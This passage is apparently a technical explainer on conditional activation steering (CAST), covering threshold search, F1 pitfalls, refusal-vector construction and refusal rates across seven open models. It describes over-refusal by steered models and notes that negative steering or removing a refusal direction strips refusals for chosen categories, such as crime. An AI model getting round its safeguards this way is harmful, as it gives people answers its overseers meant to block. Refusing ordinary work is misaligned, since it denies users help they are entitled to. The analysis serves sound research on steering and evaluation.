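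| Prompt | Score | Does the gate fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Design a virtual legal assistant for contract law | 0.0296 | Yes |
| How legal interpretations might use financial data trends | 0.0303 | Yes |
| Courtroom-style analysis of employment contracts | 0.0334 | Yes |
| How AI affects liability in medical malpractice cases | 0.0352 | Yes |
| Short story about a dog | 0.0394 | No |
| Short story about a cat | 0.0394 | No |
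| T-shirt design about the universe and mathematics | 0.0395 | No |
| Imaginary dialogue about cats | 0.0416 | No |

All eight decisions are correct, but the margins are small in absolute terms. Measured by angle, every prompt lies between 87.6° and 88.3° from the line along the condition vector, so the decisions depend on differences of less than a degree.

The scores fit the offset explanation well. The legal prompts average 0.0321 and the others 0.0400. If the hidden states have similar lengths and all the projections have the same sign, the part common to both groups is about 0.036, and the category moves the score by only about 0.004 either way. The offset is then about nine times as large as the shift the gate has to detect. The offset is probably negative, as in the last row of the earlier table, because the legal prompts score lower.

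Prompt length can't account for the separation on its own. It may contribute something, since the two short-story requests have six words each and the legal prompts are longer. But the prompt for a dialogue about cats and the question about legal interpretations both have 14 words, and they score 0.0416 and 0.0303 respectively. The malpractice question has only nine words and still falls below the threshold.

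The setting that makes this gate fire below its threshold is called "larger", meaning that the *threshold* is larger than the score. The code in Lee's library and the explanation in its tutorial both use this meaning. The description of the library's `steer()` function implies the reverse, that the gate fires when the score is larger than the threshold, and the CAST paper contains both versions in the same passage. An operator who followed the wrong version and changed the setting to "smaller" would get a model that refuses stories about cats and answers all four legal questions. It is safer to run a few known prompts through the gate and check which ones the model refuses.

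The demonstration is weak evidence that the gate recognises requests for legal advice. Three of the four legal prompts contain phrases that make their subject obvious, such as "jurisprudential methodology", "in accordance with legal procedure" and "courtroom-style", and none of the four describes a user's own legal problem. The other four prompts have nothing to do with law. None of the eight is a borderline case like the tenant's question about withholding rent or a request for a short story about a lawyer. Even among these easy cases, the two short stories are only 0.0014 above the threshold. The search that produced the threshold also gave an F1 score of 0.829. The score would have been 1 if the gate had made no mistakes on the search prompts, so it does make mistakes, and eight such clear prompts can't show which kinds of prompt it gets wrong.

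## Choosing the threshold, the layer and the comparison direction

Lee and colleagues run a *grid search* for each condition vector. The search tries every combination of layer, threshold and comparison direction on labelled prompts and keeps the one with the highest F1 score. For the demonstration's legal gate, it chose to fire when the score at layer 7 is below 0.038. The search is quick and easy to repeat. The main problem is the F1 score, because a gate can do well on it and still refuse several ordinary requests for every legal one.

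### How the search works

The search needs a condition vector, a list of prompts that should trigger the gate and a list of prompts that should not. In Lee's library it has four steps:

1. Run the model once on each prompt and record the score at every candidate layer.
2. List all combinations of layer, threshold and comparison direction.
3. For each combination, work out from the recorded scores which prompts would trigger the gate.
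4. Compute the F1 score of those decisions and keep the best combination.

Only the scoring uses the model. The rest is arithmetic on stored numbers, so trying another threshold takes almost no compute. The library's tutorial tests roughly 10,800 combinations on Hermes 2 Pro, covering layers 1 to 9, about 600 thresholds between 0 and 0.06, and both directions. For harmful prompts, this takes around ten minutes on one A100 graphics processor. The best combination is a gate at layer 7 that fires below 0.043, with an F1 score of 0.917.

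The user has to choose the range and spacing of the thresholds, and a poor choice can stop the gate from working well. By default the library tries thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Only two of these, 0.03 and 0.04, are near the scores of the eight demonstration prompts. At 0.03 the gate would refuse one of the four legal prompts, and at 0.04 it would refuse all four and three of the four others. The library's FAQ recommends a trial run on a small dataset to find a suitable range. To avoid choosing a range and spacing, the user could sort the recorded scores and try one threshold between each pair of neighbours, which covers every set of decisions the gate could make.

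The library rounds the winning threshold to three decimals but reports the F1 score from before rounding. Rounding can move the threshold by up to 0.0005, which matters when prompts score close together. When several thresholds tie, the library keeps the lowest. The tied thresholds lie very close together when there are thousands of prompts, but with a few dozen, the chosen threshold can end up at the edge of a wide gap between the two groups. A threshold in the middle of the gap would be safer.

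The search can also combine layers. In both the published pseudocode and the library, a combined gate fires if the score passes at any one of its layers, so it fires at least as often as each layer would alone. If two layers each fire wrongly on 5% of ordinary prompts, the combined gate fires wrongly on between 5% and 10%. All the layers in a combined gate share one threshold and direction, and a shared threshold works poorly when scores differ in size from layer to layer. The library uses single layers by default, and so do all the gates in the CAST paper.

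### Published settings and why they do not transfer

The table shows some of the settings that Lee and colleagues used, with layers numbered from 0:

| Model | Number of layers | Condition | Condition layer | Gate fires when the score is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 32 | Harmful | 7 | below 0.048 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 32 | Legal | 4 | below 0.021 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 32 | Health | 4 | above 0.014 |
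| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | Legal | 4 | below 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | Health | 3 | above 0.012 |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 24 | Harmful | 8 | above 0.031 |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 24 | Legal | 6 | above 0.035 |
| Zephyr | 32 | Harmful | 2 | above 0.558 |
| Danube 3 | 24 | Harmful | 15 | above 0.05 |

Lee and colleagues warn that no range of thresholds works everywhere. They found that the size of the scores depends heavily on the model and less on the condition, which is consistent with the offset making up a large part of the score.

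The comparison direction, which depends on the sign of that offset, seems to carry over between closely related models. Hermes 2 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B both belong to Meta's Llama 3 family, and their gates use the same direction for all five topics. The small Qwen model matches Hermes on only three of the five, about what chance would produce. Even within the Llama family, the thresholds differ by nearly half for legal prompts and by more than a factor of two for hate speech. Settings from a related model could therefore help in choosing a search range, but they can't replace the search.

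Thresholds don't carry over even between two versions of a gate on the same model. For legal prompts on Hermes 2 Pro, the threshold is 0.021 at layer 4 in the paper and 0.038 at layer 7 in the tutorial, which uses different training prompts. Combining the paper's threshold with the tutorial's layer would produce a gate that refuses none of the four legal demonstration prompts, because it refuses only scores below the threshold and the lowest of the four is 0.0296. The comparison direction is the same in both versions for all five topics.

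### Which layers to search

Lee and colleagues search only the first half of the layers, and the only reason they give is their experience with CAST. A fairly early layer also makes practical sense, though they don't argue this, because the model should compute the gate before the prompt reaches the behavior layers, where the refusal vector is added. Those layers start at layer 10 or later in every published setting that adds refusal.

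The published settings mostly support limiting the search to the first half of the layers. On Hermes 2 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, the best layers for the five topics all lie between 3 and 7, although the search could have gone up to 15. If later layers were steadily better, the best layers would be close to 15. These results don't rule out a second peak in the later half, which Lee and colleagues didn't search.

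Two settings fit less well. On the small Qwen model, the gate for hate speech uses layer 11, the last one in the first half, so the search might have picked a later layer without the limit. Danube's harmfulness gate uses layer 15 of 24, which breaks the stated rule, but it works reasonably well, so a layer in the second half can also separate harmful from harmless prompts. With the refusal vector always on, Danube refused 77.1% of harmful prompts and 46.0% of harmless ones. With the gate, it refused 69.8% of harmful prompts and 1.8% of harmless ones.

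Whether an early layer is enough probably depends on the rule. Interpretability researchers often describe early layers as dealing mainly with words and grammar, and middle layers as combining these into more abstract features. Words such as "copyright" and "court" indicate a legal subject, so layer 4 may well be enough to detect one. But an average over all tokens at such an early layer may reflect little more than a prompt's vocabulary, so recognising that a tenant wants advice could require a later layer if the message uses no legal terms. The CAST experiments can't show whether it does, because their legal prompts rarely ask for advice on a personal problem.

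Searching every layer takes little extra compute, because the library already runs each prompt through all the layers to generate one token. Unless the user sets a range, the library searches every layer except layer 0. An operator who wants to detect requests for advice should leave the range unset and check whether a later layer does better.

### Moving the threshold

With the layer and direction fixed, the threshold θ determines how much the model refuses. Lee and colleagues call this property *modulation*. If a gate fires below its threshold, raising θ makes it refuse more prompts and lowering θ makes it refuse fewer. If it fires above its threshold, the effect is reversed. (Their appendix warns that a threshold set too low may cause frequent, unnecessary interventions, but this applies only to gates that fire above.)

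On the eight demonstration prompts, raising the threshold by 0.01 would take the legal gate from missing half the legal prompts to refusing everything. At 0.032 it would refuse two of the four legal prompts, and at 0.038 it refuses all four and nothing else. At 0.0395 it would also refuse the two short stories about pets, and at 0.042 it would refuse all eight prompts.

Moving the threshold θ trades one kind of mistake for the other but doesn't make the gate any better at separating prompts in the category from other prompts. The *hit rate* is the share of prompts in the category for which the gate fires, and the *false-trigger rate* is the share of all other prompts for which it fires. As θ moves, both rates rise or both fall.

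Lee and colleagues don't explore modulation further, but they say that CAST is highly sensitive to its settings. Not all steering gates are this sensitive. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a sweep over 432 combinations of six constants in a different kind of gate. With the default settings, steering produced an average gain of 20.8 percentage points. Changing one constant at a time moved this gain by at most 0.2 points, except for one cap, which moved it by 6.3 points.

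CAST's sensitivity depends on how many prompts score close to the threshold. Lee's library can save every prompt's score at every layer, so an operator can plot the two groups' scores and see how much they overlap.

### What an F1 score of 0.829 allows

The F1 score combines the hit rate with *precision*, the share of the gate's firings that are right:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{hit rate}}{\text{precision}+\text{hit rate}}$$

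Both have to be high for the F1 score to be high. But precision depends on how many prompts of each kind are in the test. If the two lists are equally long, with a hit rate of *h* and a false-trigger rate of *f*, the formula becomes:

$$F_1=\frac{2h}{1+h+f}$$

A gate that fires on every prompt has *h* = *f* = 1 and scores 0.667. The grid search can always find such a gate, since practically every score is above zero and the tutorial's range of thresholds starts there. On equal lists the search will therefore report at least 0.667 for any condition vector, even a random one. The legal gate's 0.829 is a little less than halfway from there to a perfect score. (This assumes that the search behind the demonstration used equal lists. It very probably did, because the tutorial uses them and arrives at the same layer, threshold and direction.)

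An F1 score of 0.829 also leaves open which mistakes the gate makes. The table shows three gates that would all get this score on equal lists, and what each would do with 1,000 prompts of which 50 are legal:

| Hit rate | False-trigger rate | Right firings (of 50) | Wrong firings (of 950) | F1 on the 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0% | 35 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 83% | 17% | 41 | 162 | 0.33 |
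| 100% | 41% | 50 | 392 | 0.20 |

The middle row is the case in which precision and hit rate are both 0.829. This gate looks respectable when the two lists are the same size, but if only 5% of prompts were legal, four out of five firings would be mistakes. Most operators would much prefer the first gate, yet the search scores all three the same. Lee and colleagues give only the F1 score for the legal gate, so its false-trigger rate could be anywhere from 0% to about 41%.

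Maximising F1 also favours firing in doubtful cases. F1 is twice the number of correct firings divided by the sum of the number of category prompts and the number of firings. Suppose the search could make the gate fire on an extra group of prompts, a share *p* of which are legal. Each prompt adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises if *p* is more than half its current value. At an F1 of 0.829, the search would accept any group that is more than about 41% legal. If a group is 41% legal when the test lists contain equal numbers of legal and ordinary prompts, it would be less than 4% legal in traffic with 5% legal prompts. The gate would then refuse more than 25 ordinary prompts for each legal one in that group.

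Part of this is easy to fix. The tutorial runs the search on the same list it used for extraction, in which each legal prompt appears five times. This amounts to assuming that half of users ask legal questions. An operator who expects 5% could weight each group by its expected share when computing F1. The search would then rank the first gate in the table above the other two.

An F1 search doesn't always produce a gate that fires too often. For the harmfulness gate on Hermes 2 Pro, Lee and colleagues report refusals on prompts that the search had not used:

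| Setup | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 19.3% | 1.0% |
| Refusal vector always on | 98.0% | 91.8% |
| Refusal vector with gate | 83.3% | 2.4% |

If the gate is equally likely to fire whether or not the model would have refused anyway, these figures imply a hit rate of about 81% and a false-trigger rate of about 1.5%. Among 1,000 prompts of which 50 are harmful, the gate would fire on 41 harmful prompts and about 15 harmless ones.

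This estimate is rough, because the same prompts may well trigger both the gate and the model's own refusals, and refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 5 to 12 out of 500. It still suggests that the same search can produce a far more usable gate for harmfulness than the one in the middle row of the earlier table. The harmfulness task is probably also easier, because the harmless prompts are random everyday instructions, while the legal gate has to distinguish legal prompts from five other versions of the same sentences.

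### Fixing the false-trigger rate instead

An operator can instead decide how many wrong refusals are acceptable and derive the threshold from that. This requires a sample of prompts like those the model will receive but outside the category.

Suppose the target is a false-trigger rate of 1% and the sample has 999 prompts. The threshold θ is the tenth-lowest score in the sample if the gate fires below θ, or the tenth-highest if it fires above. One then measures the hit rate at θ on labelled legal prompts, repeats the process at each layer, and keeps the layer with the highest hit rate. An F1 search may choose a different layer.

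A new ordinary prompt will then trigger the gate 1% of the time on average, though the true rate depends on which prompts were sampled. With 999 prompts, it will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

The right target depends on how common the category is. If a share π of prompts is legal, the wrong firings outnumber the right ones once

$$f > \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,h$$

With a hit rate of 83%, false triggers equal correct ones in number when the false-trigger rate is 4.4% if 5% of prompts are legal, or 0.8% if only 1% are.

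The method is practical because ordinary prompts are much easier to collect than legal ones, and the false-trigger rate stays the same if the share of legal prompts changes. But the operator has to remove legal prompts from the sample first. If 5% of the sample were legal prompts, they would probably account for most of the ten lowest scores, and the gate would miss nearly all such requests. The method also can't make up for a weak condition vector. A false-trigger rate of 1% may leave a hit rate of only 30%, but knowing those two rates is more useful than knowing an F1 score.

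To confirm the result, one needs new ordinary prompts that played no part in setting the threshold. If *n* of them produce no false trigger, the data support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence when

$$0.99^{\,n} \le 0.05$$

which requires 299 prompts, or about 300. If one prompt does trigger the gate, the same claim needs about 470. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 prompts without a false trigger.

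*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) uses a related method, a gate that allows steering when a prompt's hidden state is close enough to stored examples. The cut-off is a chosen quantile of the distances between those examples. Because the examples come from the data used for steering, the quantile mostly controls how much of the intended material the gate lets through. It does not fix how often the gate fires on unrelated prompts.

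The quantile also does not apply exactly at run time, because the distances come from hidden states of questions together with answers, while the gate checks the state at the last token of the prompt. The results were sensitive to the quantile. Raising it at first improved truthfulness, as intended, but raising it further led to substantial steering on GSM8K, a set of maths problems that should not have been steered.

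*Hesitation Has a Geometry* (2026) describes a way to set the threshold without labels. Its gate steers a model at tokens where the model is uncertain about what comes next. The threshold for each new model is chosen to bring the amount of steering as close as possible to that of a reference model. Keeping the reference model's threshold would have greatly increased the steering on Llama 3.1 8B. On one set of maths problems, 10% of the reference model's solutions had 25 or more steered tokens, while 69% of Llama's solutions had at least 25 tokens above the same threshold.

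One could adapt this to CAST by choosing θ so that the gate fires on, say, 5% of unlabelled traffic, which would be a convenient starting point when changing models. But this sets only how often the gate fires, and every firing could be wrong.

### Held-out prompts

The published F1 scores may also be a little optimistic. Lee's tutorial uses the same prompts to extract the condition vector and to search for settings, though it notes that a separate validation set can be used. Lee and colleagues also chose their harmfulness settings on training data.

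Overfitting is a minor concern for the threshold, which is a single number chosen from thousands of scores. It is a larger concern for the vector, which has 4,096 numbers, because PCA may fit accidental features of the training prompts. The two groups would then look further apart on those prompts than on new ones. The effect appears to be small for harmfulness. The rough rates estimated above, which come from unseen prompts, correspond to an F1 score of about 0.89 on lists of equal size, while the tutorial reports 0.917 on its training prompts. This is only weak evidence, because the two gates also differ in other ways. The legal gate has no comparable figure.

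The usual remedy is to split the prompts into three sets: one to extract the vector, one to choose the layer, threshold and direction, and one to test the finished gate. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) closely follows this practice for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its threshold decides between diagnoses rather than controlling steering, but the problem is the same. The researchers fixed the layer and strength of steering, then chose the threshold with the highest F1 score on 100 separate images, and computed the final results once on untouched test images.

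They also estimated how much the threshold depended on those 100 images by repeatedly resampling them, choosing the threshold again each time, and including the resulting variation in their confidence intervals. The same procedure would take little compute for CAST, since it needs only the recorded scores. If θ varies widely between samples, the operator needs more prompts.

A held-out set helps only if it resembles what users will send. Splitting the tutorial's rewritten prompts into three sets would not achieve that. For a rule about legal advice, the final set should contain real users' questions and ordinary prompts that mention law, such as requests to summarise a news story about a trial. The false-trigger rate on these ordinary prompts is worth reporting separately, because a gate can wrongly refuse under 1% of general traffic and still refuse most of these prompts.

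## Adding the refusal vector once the condition is met

CAST decides once per answer whether to add the refusal vector. It scores the prompt while the model processes it, and if the score meets the condition, it adds the vector until the answer ends. In the main experiment on Hermes 2 Pro, when the model still answered a harmful prompt, it was usually because the prompt had not met the condition. The refusal vector rarely failed to produce a refusal when it was added.

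### When the software checks and when it steers

A *forward pass* is one run through all the model's layers. The first pass processes the whole prompt, and each later one processes only the newest token of the answer. Lee and colleagues check the condition only in the first pass because they want the decision to add the refusal vector to depend only on the prompt.

With the settings of the legal demonstration, which has its condition layer at 7 and its behavior layers at 15 to 23, a request goes through these steps:

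1. The prompt passes through the early layers. At layer 7 the software averages the hidden states, computes the score and stores a yes or no.
2. The prompt continues through the model. If the stored answer is yes, the software adds the refusal vector to every prompt token's hidden state at layers 15 to 23.
3. The last layer produces the first token of the answer.
4. Each new token passes through the model without a new check. If the stored answer is yes, the software adds the vector to that token's state at layers 15 to 23 as well.

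The CAST paper by Lee and colleagues describes the refusal vector as acting in the forward passes after the condition check. The AISteer360 version of the method also steers during the first pass by default. This probably matters because the first pass produces the first word of the answer. Without steering there, an answer could open with "Sure" before the vector had any effect.

The condition layer therefore has to come before the behavior layers. For Hermes 2 Pro, the published condition layers run from 3 to 7 and the behavior layers from 15 to 24. If the order were reversed, the prompt would already have passed the behavior layers when the condition was checked, and steering would begin one token late. One published setting for the small Qwen model slightly breaks this rule by checking for hate speech at layer 11, although the behavior layers start at 10. In the AISteer360 code, the first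 pass would skip the addition at layer 10 but still make it at the other ten behavior layers.

The check adds very little computation. Multiplying the averaged state by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes about 17 million multiplications, while an 8-billion-parameter model performs roughly 8 billion for every token.

When the AISteer360 code receives several prompts in one batch, it scores and steers only the first. Servers often batch requests to save time, so every user in the batch except the first would get an unsteered answer.

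### Long conversations and answers that drift

In a chat, the software normally gives the model the whole conversation each time the user sends a message. The gate then scores an average over all of it, which can cause both unwarranted refusals and missed ones.

The scores from the legal demonstration allow a rough estimate of how much unrelated text would keep a legal question from being detected. The legal prompts averaged 0.0321, the others averaged 0.0400, and the gate fires below 0.038. If a mixed conversation scores in proportion to its parts, the gate fires only when legal text makes up at least about a quarter of the tokens. A 40-token legal question would therefore go undetected after more than about 120 tokens of unrelated conversation. Conversely, a user who describes a legal dispute at length and then asks for a soup recipe might well get a refusal.

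Scoring only the newest message would avoid both mistakes, but it would miss follow-up questions such as "And what if he says no?", which are about the law only in context. An operator could score the newest message and the whole conversation separately, with a threshold for each. Lee and colleagues tested only single prompts, so their results don't show how well any of these options works.

The gate also can't catch a condition that first appears in the answer. Suppose a user asks for a checklist for moving house, and the model also explains when a landlord may keep the deposit. The prompt didn't trigger the gate, so the model isn't steered to refuse the legal advice. The main text of the CAST paper says that behaviour can change with conditions in the input or in the generated text, but the paper's appendix and the AISteer360 code both limit the check to the prompt.

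One could repeat the check about every 50 tokens with little extra compute. But one would need to search for a new threshold, because the existing one was chosen using prompts, and answers may have different scores. A late check would also stop the model halfway through an answer, after the user had read part of the advice.

### Making the refusal vector

To make the refusal vector, Lee and colleagues pick 100 random Alpaca instructions and write 100 typical openings for a refusal and 100 for a compliant answer. They combine every instruction with every pair of openings, which gives 10,000 contrasting pairs. In one pair shown in the paper, "Explain dark matter" is followed by "Sorry I can't" in one version and by "Sure! Let me" in the other. In their ICLR slides, they specify that they use the first five words of each opening.

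They then extract one vector per layer from the hidden states at the opening words of the answer. Both texts in a pair contain the same instruction, so the subject largely cancels out and the main difference is whether the answer begins by refusing. The 10,000 pairs have limited variety because they all come from the same 100 instructions and 200 openings.

The data used to build the refusal vector contains nothing about law, health or crime, so one vector per model can serve every rule. Lee and colleagues use the same method throughout. In the demonstration, the model still adapts its wording to the request. When asked to analyse employment contracts, it answers that it is not an attorney.

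Cheng and colleagues added refusal vectors at a single layer, to all prompt tokens and every generated token. They then froze the model's attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, at their unsteered values. Steering became only 8.83% less effective on average across three models. The vector therefore seems to work mostly by changing the information that tokens pass on, and much less by changing which tokens the model draws on. If that also holds for CAST, steering the prompt tokens should help produce a refusal, because every word of the answer can draw on them.

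### Setting the strength and the layers

Lee and colleagues manually choose the refusal vector's strength and the layers where they add it, without a grid search. They observe that most models represent refusal at similar depths, which narrows the choice of layers.

The published strengths and layers differ a lot between models. The strength is 1.1 for Zephyr, 1.7 for Hermes 2 Pro, 4 for the small Qwen model and 26 for Danube 3. Lee and colleagues add the vector at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24 in Hermes, and at every second layer from 10 to 28 in Zephyr. These choices look like the result of trial and error, and the paper doesn't explain what counted as a good setting or which prompts were used to judge it.

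The additions also accumulate, since each layer passes on what it receives plus an update. PCA returns vectors of length 1, so nine additions at a strength of 1.7 can shift a state by up to 15.3 if the vectors point in similar directions. Adding the vector at one more layer therefore has much the same effect as raising the strength.

Strong steering can make a model's responses less coherent. In a demonstration by Lee and colleagues, which uses a strength of 1.5, a user asks for the design of a virtual legal assistant. The steered model begins, "I am not an AI, but I can provide you with information". It then calls itself a chatbot, declines to give legal advice, which the user had not requested, and recommends a lawyer. This response would probably be unsuitable for an operator's customers. The model may ramble partly because the software keeps adding the refusal vector after the model has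 already refused.

The gate reduces the harm that a strong refusal vector does to ordinary answers. The gated model's answers match the unsteered model's word for word on the four demonstration prompts that don't trigger the gate, and they match those of the model with the vector always on for the four legal prompts. An operator can therefore choose a strength that would ruin ordinary answers, provided that the gate rarely fires on them. Users whose harmless questions trigger it by mistake would still get ruined answers.

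*COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) chooses the layer more systematically. It starts with one candidate refusal direction for each layer at each of the last five token positions. It adds each candidate to harmless prompts and measures how closely the resulting hidden states resemble those of harmful prompts. It also removes each candidate from harmful prompts and compares the resulting hidden states with those of harmless prompts. It then selects the candidate with the highest combined similarity, without using the model's answers. The paper reports steering performance comparable to earlier selection methods in tests that include eight chat models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

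The procedure selects one direction and one layer, so it would need some adaptation for CAST, which uses a set of layers. It also aims for states that resemble those of harmful prompts, which suits safety refusals but might not be the best target for a polite refusal to discuss tenancy law.

### Seven models on harmful and harmless prompts

The main experiment uses 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. Lee and colleagues ran them on seven open models from 2023 and 2024, with 1.8 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused without steering, with the refusal vector always on, and with the gate:

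| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: always on | Harmful: gated | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: always on | Harmless: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
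| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

The gate works on this test. With the vector always on, all seven models refuse a large share of harmless prompts, and six refuse over 80%. With the gate, no model refuses more than 6.8% of harmless prompts, and all seven refuse more harmful prompts than they do without steering.

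NeuralDaredevil's developer removed the model's refusal direction to "uncensor" it and then trained it further. Adding the refusal vector still brings its refusals of harmful prompts to 99.1%, so removing the direction did not eliminate the model's ability to refuse.

Danube 3 has the weakest results, mostly because of its refusal vector. It fails to refuse 103 of the 450 harmful prompts even when the vector is always on, and 136 with the gate. Hermes 2 Pro fails to refuse 9 and 75, respectively, so a better gate would help Hermes a lot but Danube only a little. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect refusal vector can cause inconsistent refusals even when the gate fires correctly. A higher strength might help Danube, since its gate doesn't fire on most harmless prompts, but the current strength of 26 may already be close to the point where its output breaks down.

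Lee and colleagues also ran two models with extensive safety training on the same prompts. Llama 3.1 8B refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones, and Llama 2 13B refused 88.4% and 3.0%. Both of gated Hermes's refusal rates are within the range of these two models or very close to it. This is impressive for a method that changes no weights, but the comparison favors CAST. Its condition vector comes from prompts written for the same 45 categories as the test, while Meta may have trained the Llama models with a different idea of harm, as Lee and colleagues note.

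### Estimating the gate's own mistakes

These refusal rates mix the gate's performance with the model's own refusals and with the strength of the refusal vector. The rough estimate given earlier for Hermes 2 Pro's gate rests on a formula, not taken from Lee and colleagues, that one can apply to the other models too. Let *b* be the refusal rate without steering, *a* the rate with the vector always on, and *g* the rate with the gate. Suppose the gate fires on a share *q* of the prompts, and that whether it fires is independent of whether the model would refuse. Then

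$$g = q\,a + (1-q)\,b \qquad\text{and so}\qquad q = \frac{g-b}{a-b}$$

On harmful prompts *q* is the hit rate, and on harmless prompts it is the false-trigger rate. For Hermes 2 Pro, the hit rate is (83.3 − 19.3) / (98.0 − 19.3), or about 81%. The same calculation for every model gives:

| Model | Estimated hit rate | Estimated false-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 83% | 2.3% |
| Danube 3 | 76% | 2.6% |
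| OLMo SFT | 82% | 0.9% |
| Zephyr | 83% | 7.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 81% | 1.5% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 159% (impossible) | 0.3% |
| NeuralDaredevil | 78% | 0.6% |

The hit rates are very similar for all the models except the large Qwen model, and with 450 prompts much of the remaining variation could be chance. The gates on these models seem to miss about one harmful prompt in five. The false-trigger rates vary much more. If 50 of every 1,000 prompts were harmful, Zephyr's gate would fire on about 41 of them and on about 66 of the 950 harmless ones.

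The large Qwen model shows that the independence assumption can fail. It refused 363 of the 450 harmful prompts unsteered, 380 with the vector always on, and 390 with the gate. Under the assumption, the gated number has to lie between the other two. If the model is deterministic, it must have refused at least ten prompts without steering that it appeared to answer with the vector on. The gate then did better than constant steering by staying closed on those prompts. Random variation between runs could also produce a gap of ten. Either way, the vector added a net 17 refusals, so the formula divides by a very small number and can't give a useful estimate for this model.

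The assumption is probably wrong for the other models too, but it matters less. A blatantly harmful prompt is more likely to trigger the gate and also more likely to be refused by the unsteered model. The model would then refuse fewer of the prompts that the gate misses than the assumption implies, and the true hit rate would be somewhat higher than the estimate.

One can also bound the gate's hit rate and false-trigger rate without the assumption, as long as the gate only switches between two fixed answers, as it does in the demonstration. With the gate, Hermes failed to refuse 75 of the 450 harmful prompts. At most 9 of these can be failures of the vector, so the gate missed at least 66 prompts. It missed at most 162, which is all 75 plus the 87 that the model refuses on its own. The hit rate is therefore between 64% and 85%. The same reasoning puts the false-trigger rate between 1.4% and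 10.6%, but the upper end is very unlikely because the gate would have to fire on every harmless prompt that the model answers even with the vector on.

### Refusing one category at a time

Lee and colleagues then tested gates for single categories: hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health consultation and crime planning. They ran each gate on 500 test prompts from every category and on 500 ordinary ones. (The published version of the paper by Lee and colleagues gives the number of base prompts as 1,200, not the preprint's 1,300. That matches the split into 700 for training and 500 for testing, so the 100 missing prompts per category were probably a slip.)

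On Hermes 2 Pro, each rule raised refusals in its own category. In their slides, Lee and colleagues make the stronger claim that one can make a model refuse only that category without affecting the others. The tutorial's legal gate casts doubt on this, because its F1 score of 0.829 means that it misses many legal prompts, triggers on many non-legal ones, or does some of both. The gate in the paper is different and could be better, but perfect separation between categories would be surprising.

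The five categories also don't test the gate equally well. Unsteered Hermes answers all four legal prompts in the demonstration, so a refusal there is almost certainly due to steering. Chat models often refuse hate speech and crime planning without steering, so refusals of those prompts are weaker evidence about the gate. The legal and health results are therefore the most relevant for an operator who wants refusals that safety training doesn't produce.

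An overall false-trigger rate could also hide confusion between two categories. If the legal gate fired on 10% of crime prompts and on nothing else outside its category, its overall rate would be only 2%, or 50 of the 2,500 non-legal test prompts. This may not matter to a company that wants to block legal advice, since it would probably not object to refusing requests to plan a crime. The same rate of confusion between legal and health prompts would be a much bigger problem for a health assistant.

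Single-category gates can also remove refusals. Adding the refusal vector with a negative strength makes the model more likely to answer, and Lee and colleagues show that this works for chosen categories. For Llama 3.1 8B, they use a strength of −1 at layers 14 to 28. This could help a hospital whose model refuses too many questions about medication. But anyone who can run the model with their own software could also use the same method to get answers about crime while leaving the model's other refusals in place.

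### What counts as a refusal

All of these refusal rates depend on an automatic detector whose design is questionable for the categories that matter here. The detector combines a list of 27 words and phrases with a small language model that someone else had trained to classify answers as normal or as rejections. An answer counts as a refusal if the model labels it a rejection or if it contains anything on the list.

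Some entries are reasonable, such as "i cannot" and "not able", but others indicate a topic rather than a refusal, including "illegal", "violation", "consequences", "violence", "harassment" and "harm". The detector would count a helpful answer about tenancy law as a refusal if it explained the consequences of breaking a lease, and would do the same for a bank robbery story that mentioned violence. If the detector matches substrings, as such checks usually do, "harm" also matches "pharmacy", and "an ai" matches "an airline".

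Without steering, the seven models' refusal rates on harmless everyday prompts range from 0.0% to 5.2%, so the detector can't have mistaken ordinary answers for refusals more often than that. The list also works well on the eight demonstration prompts, where none of the unsteered answers contains a listed phrase and all four gated answers to legal prompts do. But those answers stop after 50 tokens, and a longer answer has more chances to mention harm or consequences.

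The error could be much larger on legal, crime and other harmful prompts. It may partly explain why NeuralDaredevil, which its developer meant to uncensor, appears to refuse 25.8% of harmful prompts. Further training could also have restored some real refusals, and the only way to tell how many are real is to read the answers.

This kind of error raises the reported refusal rate both with and without steering. Suppose a legal gate fires on 71% of legal prompts, the model refuses all of those, and the detector wrongly flags 20% of ordinary legal answers as refusals. The reported rate would be about 77% instead of 71% with the gate, and 20% instead of zero without steering. The error therefore overstates the final rate and understates the improvement. It affects the estimated hit rates less, because the formula compares three rates from the same detector and would still hold if all three included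 some wrongly flagged answers.

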